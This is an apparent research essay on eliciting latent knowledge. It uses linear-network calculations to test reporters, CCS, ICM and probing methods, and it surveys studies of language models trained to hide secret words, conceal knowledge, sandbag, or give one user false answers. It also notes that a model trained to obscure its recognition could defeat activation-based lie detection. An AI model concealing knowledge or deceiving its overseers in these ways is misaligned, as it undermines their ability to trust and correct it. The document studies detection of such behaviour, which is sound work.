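The cut network has no error on its five remaining outputs, so the gradient is zero for both matrices. Gradient descent without weight decay, on all the items at once or on random batches, would never remove the grouping. The same is true if the loss includes the two silenced outputs with targets of zero, because those outputs are already zero.

The result is different if nothing is cut and gradient descent instead continues from the fully trained network, with the targets for "moves" and "has roots" changed to zero. The weights start balanced and stay balanced, so the final hidden kernel must be the matrix square root of the new output kernel. This hidden kernel has 1.31 on the diagonal and 0.31 everywhere else, and the salmon's score is 0.

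This is an instance of the 2022 theorem by Braun and colleagues on balanced starting weights. The theorem also covers weights left over from an earlier task. They write that the initialization is "completely overwritten". Their paper also gives an exact formula for how the outputs and the hidden kernel change during training.

In the running example, the grouping disappears from the hidden layer before the outputs go silent. A numerical solution of the equations shows that by 0.4τ, the difference between animals and plants in the output for moving has fallen from 1 to about 0.47, while the salmon's score from the hidden layer has fallen from 0.27 to 0.03. The silenced outputs' errors cause W₁ to shrink the animal-plant pattern, and the four outputs that still depend on the pattern can't restore its extra stretch.

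The cut network and the retrained network end with the same seven outputs, each with a squared error of 4 on the original table, so they score the same on any measure of forgetting based on outputs. Only the hidden layer shows that one of them has kept the grouping. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models, where developers want to know whether hazardous knowledge is gone or merely hidden at the output. Its method uses a model's activations to identify which of several candidate answers the model recognizes as correct. The method recovered answers from models trained to underperform deliberately, but a model trained to obscure its recognition could defeat it.

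Even after a cut, weight decay erases the grouping by slowly shrinking the norm of the weights while the network still fits its data. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates this drift with a model that has two weights and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from −1 and 1, the weights quickly reach about 0 and 2, which fit the example. They then drift slowly to 1 and 1, the smallest weights that fit it, and the model can add any two numbers. Musat proves that, with very weak decay and very small steps, a network that fits its data moves along the set of zero-loss weights in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), finds that this drift begins after a time of order one over the decay strength. Both papers use it to explain grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized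 its training data.

The drift can be calculated for the living things. Suppose weight decay shrinks every weight at a rate δ. The loss gradient still changes W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ equally, while decay shrinks both at rate 2δ, so their difference shrinks by a factor of exp(−2δt). Along the animal-plant pattern, the cut leaves a difference of 1.155 in favor of the first matrix. If decay is weak enough for the outputs to stay essentially correct, the pattern's strength in the hidden kernel is

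√(1 + x²/4) + x/2, where x = 1.155 exp(−2δt)

The strength of the within-pair contrasts stays at 1, which gives the salmon's score:

| Time since the cut | Strength of animal-plant pattern | Salmon's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5/δ | 1.23 | 0.11 |
| 1/δ | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| 2/δ | 1.01 | 0.005 |

With a step size of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, a time of 1/δ is 10,000 steps. The outputs hardly change during this time, so someone watching the loss would not notice the grouping disappear. The network ends with the same kernel values, 1.31 and 0.31, as one trained on the five properties from the start. Weight decay removes the grouping even though this lowers the sum of squared weights by less than 4%, from 10.85 to the minimum of 10.47.

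What a balanced network has already learned doesn't help it learn related material, either. Braun and colleagues trained a network on a hierarchy of eight living things and then on a color hierarchy of the same items. It learned the second no faster than a network starting from random weights of similar size. The network did worse when the change was a swap of two neighboring items in the first hierarchy. In the running example, exchanging the properties of the canary and the salmon reverses the sign of their mode. Both matrices shrink toward zero along that mode and, in theory, stay there, with the two animals merged in the hidden layer. In a simulation, rounding errors eventually let the network learn the swap, but after a long delay. Dominé and colleagues show that unbalanced starting weights of the kind they study avoid this problem, although later training can still overwrite what the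 network learned first.

### A language model with a secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) more closely approximated the kind of secret that ELK is about. They fine-tuned 20 copies of the language model Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, each with a different secret word. The training conversations contained hints about the word and wrong guesses, but never the word. Each model had to infer its word from the hints it was learning to give, and learned not to confirm the word even when a player guessed it.

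The secret-word models clearly use their secret words, since they can't give good hints without them, but they also report them indirectly. None of the 20 models revealed its word in ten direct requests, yet for 95% of them, a second language model that saw only the hints guessed the word at least once in ten attempts. The linear network is a more convincing example of not reporting a fact, since its outputs contain no information about the pairing, but a less convincing example of using one, since those outputs would be just as accurate without it.

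This difference also affects how well the knowledge survives training. Cywiński and colleagues also used weight decay, but a model that forgot its word would give worse hints, so training on the hints would push it to recover the word. Nothing in the linear network's loss protects the grouping. If the remaining outputs needed the grouping, it would be safer, but it would probably also leave traces in those outputs, as the word does in the hints.

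The word is also accessible inside the models. A technique called the logit lens applies a model's final readout to an earlier layer to show which words score highest there. Its top five candidates included the secret in at least one of ten attempts for 75% of the models, and its top candidate was the secret in at least one attempt for 35%. These figures may overstate how well the method works. In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) report that training only on the game had biased the activations of earlier secret-word models toward the secret. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

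The follow-up also tests whether training put the secret there. Some of its other models tailor their answers to a user of one gender while denying that they know the user's gender. Information from inside these models helped a second model identify the gender, but the same information from the original, untuned model did not. The equivalent control for the living things would be a network trained on only the five remaining properties.

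Researchers built all of these secrets, but *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Qwen3 models that, unlike the cut network, were not designed as test cases. These models have correct knowledge about politically sensitive topics but are trained to conceal it.

### Where the grouping came from, and for whom it is hidden

A correct objection to the linear example is that the two deleted rows, rather than depth, created the grouping. Those rows were the only part of the table that distinguished one pairing from another. Training on the five remaining properties alone gives the animal-plant pattern no extra strength, however many matrices the network has.

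Depth does explain why the grouping remains after those rows are deleted. In a one-matrix network, each property has its own row of weights, and training never mixes the rows. Deleting the rows for moving and roots leaves five rows that would be the same under any of the three pairings, so the network keeps none of the 1.58 bits. In the two-matrix network, training on all seven properties shaped W₁, and the outputs for the remaining five still depend on it.

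That is a better reason than the comment in the original thread gave for distinguishing a regression from "a 2 layer network solving many related problems". Having several outputs matters as much as having a hidden layer. If "animal" were the network's only output, silencing it would leave the hidden direction with no output to affect, so the fact would fail the use test.

The pairing is hidden from someone who sees only numbered inputs and outputs. To them, the three pairings are equally plausible until they look at the hidden layer. The hidden layer shows only that items 1 and 2 belong together, so the name "animal" has to come from a label. Someone who knows that the first input stands for a canary already knows that it is an animal, but that knowledge comes from outside the network.

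The SmartVault's owners have a harder problem, because they can't see the theft themselves and nobody supplied the answer during training. The person who trained the linear network wrote the table, so the network can fail to report the pairing to a later questioner, but it holds no fact that person didn't know.

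## Testing elicitation methods on linear networks

Linear networks are convenient for testing elicitation methods because the builder can know everything the network holds and can therefore grade a method's answers. A useful test must also be one that a method can fail. Training a probe for "animal" with all four living things labeled is not a useful test, because the probe will succeed on any sufficiently wide layer. There should also be some reason to expect a failure to recur in larger models.

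Christiano and colleagues give such a reason when they defend their simple test cases. They expect real AI systems to reason in messier ways than a Bayes net, but they doubt that this would make an honest reporter easier to train. They would find it odd if a method worked on realistic predictors but failed on a simple one. By this argument, a method's failure on a linear predictor is stronger evidence than its success.

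### Two reporters in one hidden layer

The direct translator and the human simulator both fit in a layer with two hidden units:

h = (az, bc)

Here z is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is gone, and c is 1 if the camera shows a convincing image of a diamond. The numbers a and b set the scales of the two units. A linear reporter with weights p₁ and p₂ outputs p₁az + p₂bc.

In every scenario used to train the reporter, z = c. Obvious tampering doesn't break this rule, because a viewer who notices it concludes that the diamond is gone. The reporter therefore fits its training data whenever ap₁ + bp₂ = 1, which allows infinitely many reporters. Three of them matter most:

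| Reporter | Weights | Squared length of weights | Answer when the diamond is gone but the camera shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | (1/a, 0) | 1/a² | 0 |
| Human simulator | (0, 1/b) | 1/b² | 1 |
| Minimum-norm | (a, b)/(a² + b²) | 1/(a² + b²) | b²/(a² + b²) |

Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the minimum-norm reporter, because every step adds a multiple of (a, b), the only nonzero activity in the training data. For the stolen diamond, this reporter outputs 0.8 if a = 1 and b = 2, and 0.2 if the values are swapped. With a cutoff of 0.5, it is wrong in the first case and right in the second, although the training labels are the same in both. Adding more training scenarios of the same kind would not change either output.

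A single label for a concealed theft determines which reporter fits the labels. If the label is correct, the reporter must set p₂ to zero, which makes it an exact direct translator regardless of the scales. If the labeler is fooled and marks the diamond as safe, only the human simulator fits. Christiano and colleagues argue more generally that any human error in the labels favors the simulator, which copies the error.

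### Why the camera may have the larger scale

A predictor trained on camera images has many outputs that depend on the picture and perhaps few that depend on the diamond. Suppose it outputs 16 pixels, each equal to c, and the reading of one pressure sensor under the pedestal, equal to z. Its inputs are z and c. The predictor's training data includes concealed thefts, so z and c sometimes differ. The person questioning the reporter sees only the pixels.

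The end-to-end map M then has one 1 in its column for z and sixteen 1s in its column for c. In a balanced two-matrix network, the hidden kernel is the matrix square root of MᵀM, so this kernel has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The scales are the square roots of the diagonal entries, a = 1 and b = 2, so the reporter outputs 0.8.

With four balanced matrices, the answer also depends on which layer the reporter reads:

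| Where the reporter reads | b²/a² | Answer for the stolen diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 | 0.50 |
| First hidden layer | 2 | 0.67 |
| Second hidden layer | 4 | 0.80 |
| Third hidden layer | 8 | 0.89 |
| Outputs | 16 | 0.94 |

Each matrix amplifies the signal for the picture more than the signal for the diamond, so a reporter behaves more like the human simulator when it reads from layers nearer the outputs.

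The result doesn't depend much on treating the picture as a separate input. The inputs can instead be z and a tampering signal t, with each pixel showing z + t. In that setup, a reporter that reads the hidden layer of a two-matrix network and is trained on examples without tampering outputs 16/21, or about 0.76, for a concealed theft.

The example needs the pressure sensor, however. Without it, no output depends on z separately from c, and a balanced network gives z a scale of zero. The reporter then has nothing to translate and outputs 1. The diamond's state is latent for someone who sees only the camera output, but not for someone who sees every output, so the example tests reporters without being a full case of latent knowledge.

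### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity also arises outside linear models. In their setting, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches its own best guess. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training situations but would make some elsewhere. The theorem also assumes that the training strategy might produce any agent that answers optimally in every training situation. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator, their generalization of the human simulator, instead of an honest agent.

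The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator expects. Both goals call for the same answers during training, so an agent that always pursues the second is optimal in training, and an indifferent strategy cannot rule it out. Once the evaluator starts making mistakes, the agent gives the same wrong answers. In the linear example, z and c correspond to the two goals, and the agents are the points on the line ap₁ + bp₂ = 1.

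A companion theorem covers evaluators who already make predictable mistakes during training. Under some conditions on the environment, every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, as with the single wrong label above.

The main theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely that is. It also assumes that the agent and its developers share the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them, which removes several other difficulties. Gradient descent violates the assumption of indifference because it picks one reporter out of the many that fit. In the linear example, that reporter gives the right answer when a is larger than b and the wrong one when b is larger. Developers relying on gradient descent to pick the right reporter would need to know the scales, which they can't learn from the reporter's behavior in training.

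Researchers could also use the weights. The theorem covers strategies that depend only on behavior, and two reporters that behave identically in training can still have different weights. In the pressure sensor example, a researcher can tell from W₂ which hidden direction feeds the 16 pixels. If the researcher removes that direction from what the reporter can read, training on the same labels produces an exact direct translator.

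The removal gives an exact translation here because z and c occupy orthogonal hidden directions. When each pixel shows z + t, the same removal gives −0.8 instead of 0 for a stolen diamond. That value is on the correct side of the cutoff, but the translation is no longer exact. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability-based feedback as future work but don't analyze it.

### Contest proposals in the linear example

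The Alignment Research Center grouped most of the contest entries into families and gave a counterexample for each. The linear example turns several of these families into short calculations. Every reporter that fits the training data has the form

θz + (1 − θ)c

where θ = 1 is the direct translator and θ = 0 is the human simulator.

One family of methods rewards reporters whose answers differ between two worlds that look the same on camera. For linear reporters, that difference is the absolute value of θ, so the reward is the same for θ = 3 and θ = −3, and higher for both than for the direct translator. The reporter with θ = −3 answers 1 for a safe diamond and 4 for a stolen one, which makes it more misleading than the human simulator. The center's own counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick a world consistent with the video. Its answers vary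 as much as the reward requires without being true.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. The most direct version compares worlds that produce similar activations in the predictor. The center objected that a predictor's internal state might not vary continuously with the world. A linear predictor's state does, so this objection doesn't apply here, but the proposal still fails. The most a linear reporter's answer can change per unit change in the activations is the norm of its weight vector, so the smoothest reporter is the minimum-norm one, which answers 0.8.

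Other entries penalized reporters for depending on too many of the predictor's activations. Counting activations doesn't help, because the translator and the simulator each use one. Penalizing the sum of the absolute weights is worse, because it selects whichever unit has the larger scale. With a = 1 and b = 2, the reporter becomes an exact human simulator.

A more promising variant trains a second model, a reconstructor, to predict the video from the activations that the reporter uses, and penalizes the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds. On the original training scenarios, z predicts the video as well as c does. But if the reconstructor is also given scenarios with concealed thefts, it makes errors when it has only z, so the penalty favors the direct translator. Nobody has to label the thefts or even know which scenarios contain them.

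The center's counterexample to this family is a reporter that chooses, for each input, which activations to read. A linear reporter can't do this because it has the same weights for every input, so the reconstructor's success here is weak evidence that it would work on a more flexible reporter.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues took a different approach in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which uses no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from pairs of texts that give opposite answers to the same question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It normalizes the activations for the "yes" texts and the "no" texts separately, which removes the average difference between the two words. It then trains a probe that assigns each text a probability of being true, p(x⁺) for one member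 of the pair and p(x⁻) for the other, to minimize

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second, confidence, penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve as low a loss as truth. Both terms of the loss are zero for a probe that gives p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for every question with the property, and the reverse for every other question. They also prove that, with a symmetric version of the confidence term, any probe can be converted into one that has the same loss but classifies the questions in any chosen way. These results show that such functions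 exist, but, as they note, a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them.

Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that training can find some of them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion. A probe that does this comes close to a human simulator, and Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

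A linear layer reproduces part of this problem. Suppose that truth, t, and sentiment, g, each take the value 1 or −1 and both reverse between the members of a pair:

x⁺ = (at, bg) and x⁻ = (−at, −bg)

Every linear probe without a constant term now gives probabilities that sum to one, so the consistency term is zero in every direction and only the confidence term distinguishes one direction from another. With a = 1, b = 2 and probe weights of length one, a probe that reads truth has a loss of 0.072 and one that reads sentiment has a loss of 0.014. If the weights can grow without limit, the loss approaches zero in almost every direction, as in the theorem.

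Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the confidence term accounts for much of the probe's accuracy in real models too. They probed Llama-2-7b for the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The full loss gave 93% accuracy, the confidence term alone gave 94%, and the consistency term alone gave 67%. They showed that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most.

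Schouten and Bloem replace the CCS loss with an eigenvalue problem, which ranks every direction by how strongly it reverses between the members of a pair. On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something good or bad. The next direction identified the more plausible answer with 70% accuracy, while the best of 30 CCS probes reached 68%. In the linear example, one version of their method scores the directions in proportion to a² and b², so it ranks sentiment first and truth second. Another version measures the reversal relative to each direction's variance and scores the two directions equally. A researcher would learn that there are two candidates but not which one is truth.

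Normalization doesn't reliably remove the difference in scale. CCS divides each unit's activity by its standard deviation, which would make a and b equal if truth and sentiment each had their own unit. But after a 45-degree rotation of the hidden layer, both units have the same standard deviation, so the division leaves the two-to-one ratio unchanged.

The linear example does not reproduce the banana experiment. The added word is the same in both members of a pair, so a probe that reads it gives them equal probabilities, which the consistency term penalizes. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a word can still mislead CCS in a language model. The model may have a separate direction for a combination of features, such as whether exactly one of "the word is banana" and "the answer is positive" is true. This combination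 reverses between the members of a pair. A linear network can't compute it from the separate features, so CCS would have passed this test in a linear network, although it failed in Chinchilla.

Laurito and colleagues reduce the problem by clustering the pairs by their average activations and normalizing each cluster separately. In Mistral-7B, this raised the average accuracy of CCS on prompts with distracting words from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on labels. They say the method doesn't help distinguish knowledge from simulated knowledge.

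### A newer method without labels

By 2025, CCS was well behind the best unsupervised methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The labels must also follow simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a math problem can't both be true. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and revises them as it adds more. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

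| Task | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Identifying true answers (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

The CCS figures are a best case, since they come from the best layer and the better of the probe's two orientations. On the first two tasks, ICM came within about one percentage point of training on correct labels. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, though, because ICM fine-tunes a whole model and CCS trains only a linear probe.

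The living things allow a simplified version of ICM's search. Label all four items, then predict each label from the other three with a minimum-norm probe on the hidden layer of the minimum-weight-norm network. The score is the average prediction multiplied by the assigned label, so a positive score means that the labels tend to support one another:

| Labels | Score |
|---|---|
| All four the same | 0.49 |
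| Animals against plants | 0.22 |
| Canary and oak against salmon and rose | −0.35 |

Giving every item the same label scores highest. Wen and colleagues found the same degenerate solution in language models and used logical rules to exclude it. When each label must appear twice, the search finds the division into animals and plants without human labels. In the names network, where all items are equally different, every labeling scores 0, so the search cannot single one out.

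This search could never find the division "canary or oak". Wen and colleagues demonstrated the same limitation by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM recovered this preference no better than chance. The search finds whichever division the model already represents most strongly, which is useful for elicitation only if the questioner wants that division.

### Linear networks as calibration tools

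Researchers already use linear networks to check other methods of analyzing networks. Braun and colleagues used them to show how measures of representational similarity can mislead, and Yang and colleagues used them to predict when a probe will transfer between contexts. The most developed example is work on the local learning coefficient, which measures how many ways a network's weights can change without much effect on its loss.

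Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. For a single weight with a target of 6 and squared loss, the range of acceptable weights has a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. For two weights whose product must be 6, the acceptable weights form a thin strip along a curve, and the strip's width is also proportional to √ε, so λ is again 1/2. If the minimum were isolated, λ would usually be half the number of weights, which is 1 here.

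Researchers cannot calculate λ exactly for most neural networks, so they estimate it by randomly sampling weights near a trained solution. They can calculate it exactly for deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues tested their estimates on linear networks with randomly generated weights, but compared the estimates only with the smallest λ that any optimal weights could have. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) improved the test in *From Global to Local* by generating weights whose exact λ they could calculate.

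Five sampling algorithms were tested on linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. Two that adapt their step size to each weight estimated λ accurately over a wider range of settings than the standard algorithm, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. At the settings where the standard algorithm was accurate on average, many of its runs diverged. It consistently underestimated λ for the solutions with the smallest λ, but was accurate for less extreme solutions. Calculating λ exactly for these less extreme solutions was practical only in networks with up to about 10,000 weights.

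Hitchcock and Hoogland then applied the standard algorithm and one of the adaptive ones to a small transformer trained on text. The adaptive algorithm again gave more consistent estimates, and when its step size was too large it failed visibly instead of returning a plausible wrong number. Because the transformer's true λ is unknown, they could compare the algorithms' stability but not their accuracy. The result supports using linear networks to choose between algorithms, but it doesn't show that an algorithm calibrated on them gives correct values for other models. Hitchcock and Hoogland also caution that linear networks may lack some kinds of flat region found in other models.

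### From calibration to elicitation

A similar benchmark for ELK would test several elicitation methods on linear predictors with known hidden contents, then check whether the methods ranked in the same order on a language model. None of the elicitation studies discussed here reports such an experiment, though other studies may. The CCS and ICM experiments used language models, and Friedl and colleagues' results are purely theoretical.

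Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model's outputs train a stronger one, comes closer. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) cite earlier theory that used linear models or fixed random features, and one study with a linear convolutional network as the weak teacher, but they analyze two-layer nonlinear networks. In their setup, the strong model has learned from pretraining which s-dimensional subspace contains the direction relevant to a task, but not the direction itself. They prove that training on the weak model's outputs can find the direction with a number of examples that grows roughly as s^(3/2), regardless of the input's full dimension.

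This is elicitation in the sense that the weak teacher brings out something the strong model had already partly learned. But the proof guarantees accuracy only down to the level of the teacher's errors, and it requires the teacher to be nearly right about the task. A teacher who trusted the camera would not meet that requirement in the scenarios where the diamond is gone.

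## What linear networks leave out

An elicitation method can pass every test on a linear network and still fail on a language model, because a language model can give untruthful answers in ways a linear network can't. For example, it can answer one person truthfully and another falsely.

### Telling Bob the opposite

Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be 1 if Alice asks about it and −1 if Bob does. A network that tells Alice the truth and Bob the opposite must output the product tb. A linear network with t and b as inputs can output only a weighted sum of them, plus a constant if it has an input that is always on. The last column shows how close one such sum comes:

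| Statement | Asker | Required output, tb | t + b − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Alice | 1 | 1 |
| False | Alice | −1 | −1 |
| True | Bob | −1 | −1 |
| False | Bob | 1 | −3 |

No choice of weights gets all four cases right. In any weighted sum, the outputs for "true, Alice" and "false, Bob" add up to twice the constant, because the contributions of t and b cancel. The outputs for "false, Alice" and "true, Bob" add up to the same number, but the required totals are 2 and −2. Adding layers doesn't help, because the end-to-end map is still a single matrix.

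The sum in the last column gives Bob the answer "false" for every statement. But its exact outputs for him still differ by 2 between true and false statements, so anyone who knows about the shift can undo it. The truth therefore does not count as unreported.

A linear network can produce tb if every combination of statement and asker has its own input unit, because it then only has to store a table with four entries. A balanced network trained on that table gives Bob false answers, but it has just one mode, and its hidden layer carries only tb, with no separate record of the truth. Alice's true statements and Bob's false ones produce identical hidden activity, so a probe trained on Alice's questions would be right about all of hers and wrong about all of Bob's.

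### Quirky language models

Language models can do what the table requires and also represent the truth internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice. When it contained Bob, the answers followed a plausible but wrong rule, such as that the most populous city in a region is its capital. Although Bob's answers don't simply reverse Alice's, the task still requires more than addition, because the truth has to affect the answer differently for each name.

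Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The training labels fit both "the correct answer" and "what the model will say", much as the labels in the vault fit both the direct translator and the human simulator. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, then rescaled the score so that 0% matches a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and 100% matches a probe trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 89%.

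In a harder test, the probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to judge the hardest quarter of Bob's:

| Probe | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference between the average activations for true and false statements | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

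CCS needs no labels, so in principle it can learn from questions that nobody can answer. Here, adding those questions made it much worse.

Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. The two reporters in the vault example suggest one possible reason. The truth and the answer the model is about to give agree on all of Alice's questions, so a minimum-norm probe trained on them would follow whichever has the larger scale, and the answer may well have the larger scale near the output. Mallen and colleagues didn't measure these scales. Their remedy is to use the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best layer's probe.

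They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without correcting them. They recorded probe outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and flagged questions whose probe outputs were far from that distribution. On average, this ranked one of Bob's hard questions as more anomalous than one of Alice's about 95% of the time, although the detector was fitted without any of Bob's examples.

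Whether these models have latent knowledge, as the five tests define it, depends on Bob's rule. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if it equals the correct sum with the first digit raised by one. A model has to work out the correct sum to apply that rule, so its answer to Bob depends on that sum. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, Bob's rule depends only on whether words such as "not" appear. A probe that recovers the truth in that task has found information the model contains but may not be using to answer Bob. In both tasks, a questioner can ask for the truth by changing the name to Alice, so the models are a stand-in for cases where nobody knows such a prompt.

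### More features than units

Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is also missing from linear networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small models to compress a list of features, x, into a few hidden units and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx and x′ = Wᵀh + b

With 20 features and five hidden units, the linear model always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A second version, which applied a ReLU to the reconstruction, did the same when features were usually present, but it represented more than five as features became rarer.

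An example with two features and one hidden unit shows why. Let h = x₁ − x₂, with b = 0. If only the first feature is present, with value 0.8, the reconstruction before the ReLU is (0.8, −0.8), and the ReLU removes the false −0.8. If only the second is present, with the same value, h is −0.8 and the ReLU correctly leaves (0, 0.8). When both are present at 0.8, h is 0 and both are lost, but this adds little to the average error if it rarely happens. In the linear model, the false −0.8 stays and adds as much squared error as leaving out a feature of that size. Elhage and colleagues show that the linear model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

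Superposition can make a probe unreliable. In the one-unit example, a probe for the first feature reads only h, so it misses that feature whenever the second is equally strong. If the second feature never occurred in the probe's training data, that data would not reveal the failure. A linear model that has dropped the second feature can't be used to test for this problem. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of what they found generalizes to real networks, but the limit on the linear model has been proved.

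### Conclusions that addition cannot reach

The linear predictor used earlier to compare reporters received the state of the diamond as an input. A real predictor would have to infer it. Suppose that c is 1 if the camera shows a diamond, p is 1 if a pressure sensor registers its weight, and the picture is fake exactly when c = 1 and p = 0. The conclusion "fake" is then c(1 − p), which again contains a product. If all four combinations are equally common, the closest weighted sum is

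0.25 + 0.5c − 0.5p

This gives 0.75 for a fake and at most 0.25 otherwise, so a cutoff of 0.5 gives the right conclusion. But a linear network has no cutoffs between its layers, so a later layer can't use that conclusion in further computation.

Every hidden value in a linear network is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a person who sees the inputs and knows the weights can easily compute it. In the SmartVault example, the owners could watch the same footage as the predictor and still fail to work out what the thief did. A linear network can model a person who lacks some of the inputs, but not one who has them all and still can't follow the reasoning.

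### What survives the nonlinearity

The linear theory of how training begins from small weights applies better to nonlinear networks. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) prove that when a deep ReLU network leaves the saddle at zero weights along the fastest direction, the weight matrices of its deeper layers are close to rank one. Their bound on the ratio of the second singular value to the first shrinks as ℓ^(−1/4), where ℓ counts layers from the input, so it only halves between layer 16 and layer 256. The ReLU also has less effect in deeper layers, so the later part of the network is nearly linear.

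In a deep linear network, every matrix is close to rank one at this stage, but Bantzis and colleagues give an example of a ReLU network in which the first matrix has rank two and only the later ones have rank one. A probe on a deep layer could then find little more than one distinction, while an early layer might contain others. They conjecture that training then visits further saddles, as in linear networks, and that each raises the "bottleneck rank", the smallest number of dimensions through which the network's function can pass. They prove results only for the escape from the first saddle.

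Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first escape takes with smooth activation functions such as tanh. If the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary size, the time is proportional to:

| Layers that start small | Escape time | Effect of dividing ε by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/Γ | None |
| 2 | ln(1/ε)/Γ | Adds a constant |
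| 3 | 1/(εΓ) | Multiplies it by 10 |
| 4 | 1/(ε²Γ) | Multiplies it by 100 |

For two and three layers, the dependence on ε matches what Jacot and colleagues found in linear networks. The proof relies on balance between the layers, which gradient flow preserves exactly in a linear network but only approximately here. For an activation function σ, the error in this approximation depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), which is zero if σ is linear. For tanh it is about −2z³/3, which is less than a thousandth in magnitude when z is 0.1.

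Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average product of the target and the input, and the theory requires it to be above zero. If the target is tb and the four cases are equally common, Γ is exactly zero. The theory therefore doesn't cover the task of telling Bob the opposite. If Alice asked three-quarters of the questions, the average product of tb and t would be 0.5, and the first steps of training would push the network toward telling both of them the truth. It would have to learn the exception for Bob later. (These two-valued inputs don't meet all of the theorem's assumptions, but the same average controls the first steps from small weights.)

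Rawal and DeWeese find that a network with a single output, trained on a target made of several nonlinear features, leaves the first saddle in one movement rather than feature by feature. This agrees with the linear case, where one output gives only one mode. The network in the living things example learns in stages because it has seven outputs.

### Gates that restore context

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) add context to a linear network through gates, which switch units or connections on or off for each input. The parts left on are linear, so the training equations keep much of their earlier form. Their simplest example is a four-case task with the same structure as Alice and Bob's. They gave each case its own pathway and solved the training equations exactly, and the solution closely matched simulations of ordinary ReLU networks with 128 hidden units.

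One shared first matrix and two gated readouts are enough for Alice and Bob. If the weights start small and the two ask equally many questions, the hidden activity ends at 1.19t for both, with a readout weight of 0.84 for Alice and −0.84 for Bob. A probe trained on Alice's questions then recovers the truth from all of Bob's. Unlike the four-entry linear table, this network represents the truth in its hidden layer and computes Bob's wrong answer from it. Bob can recover the truth by reversing the answer he gets, so it is hidden from him only while he doesn't know about the reversal.

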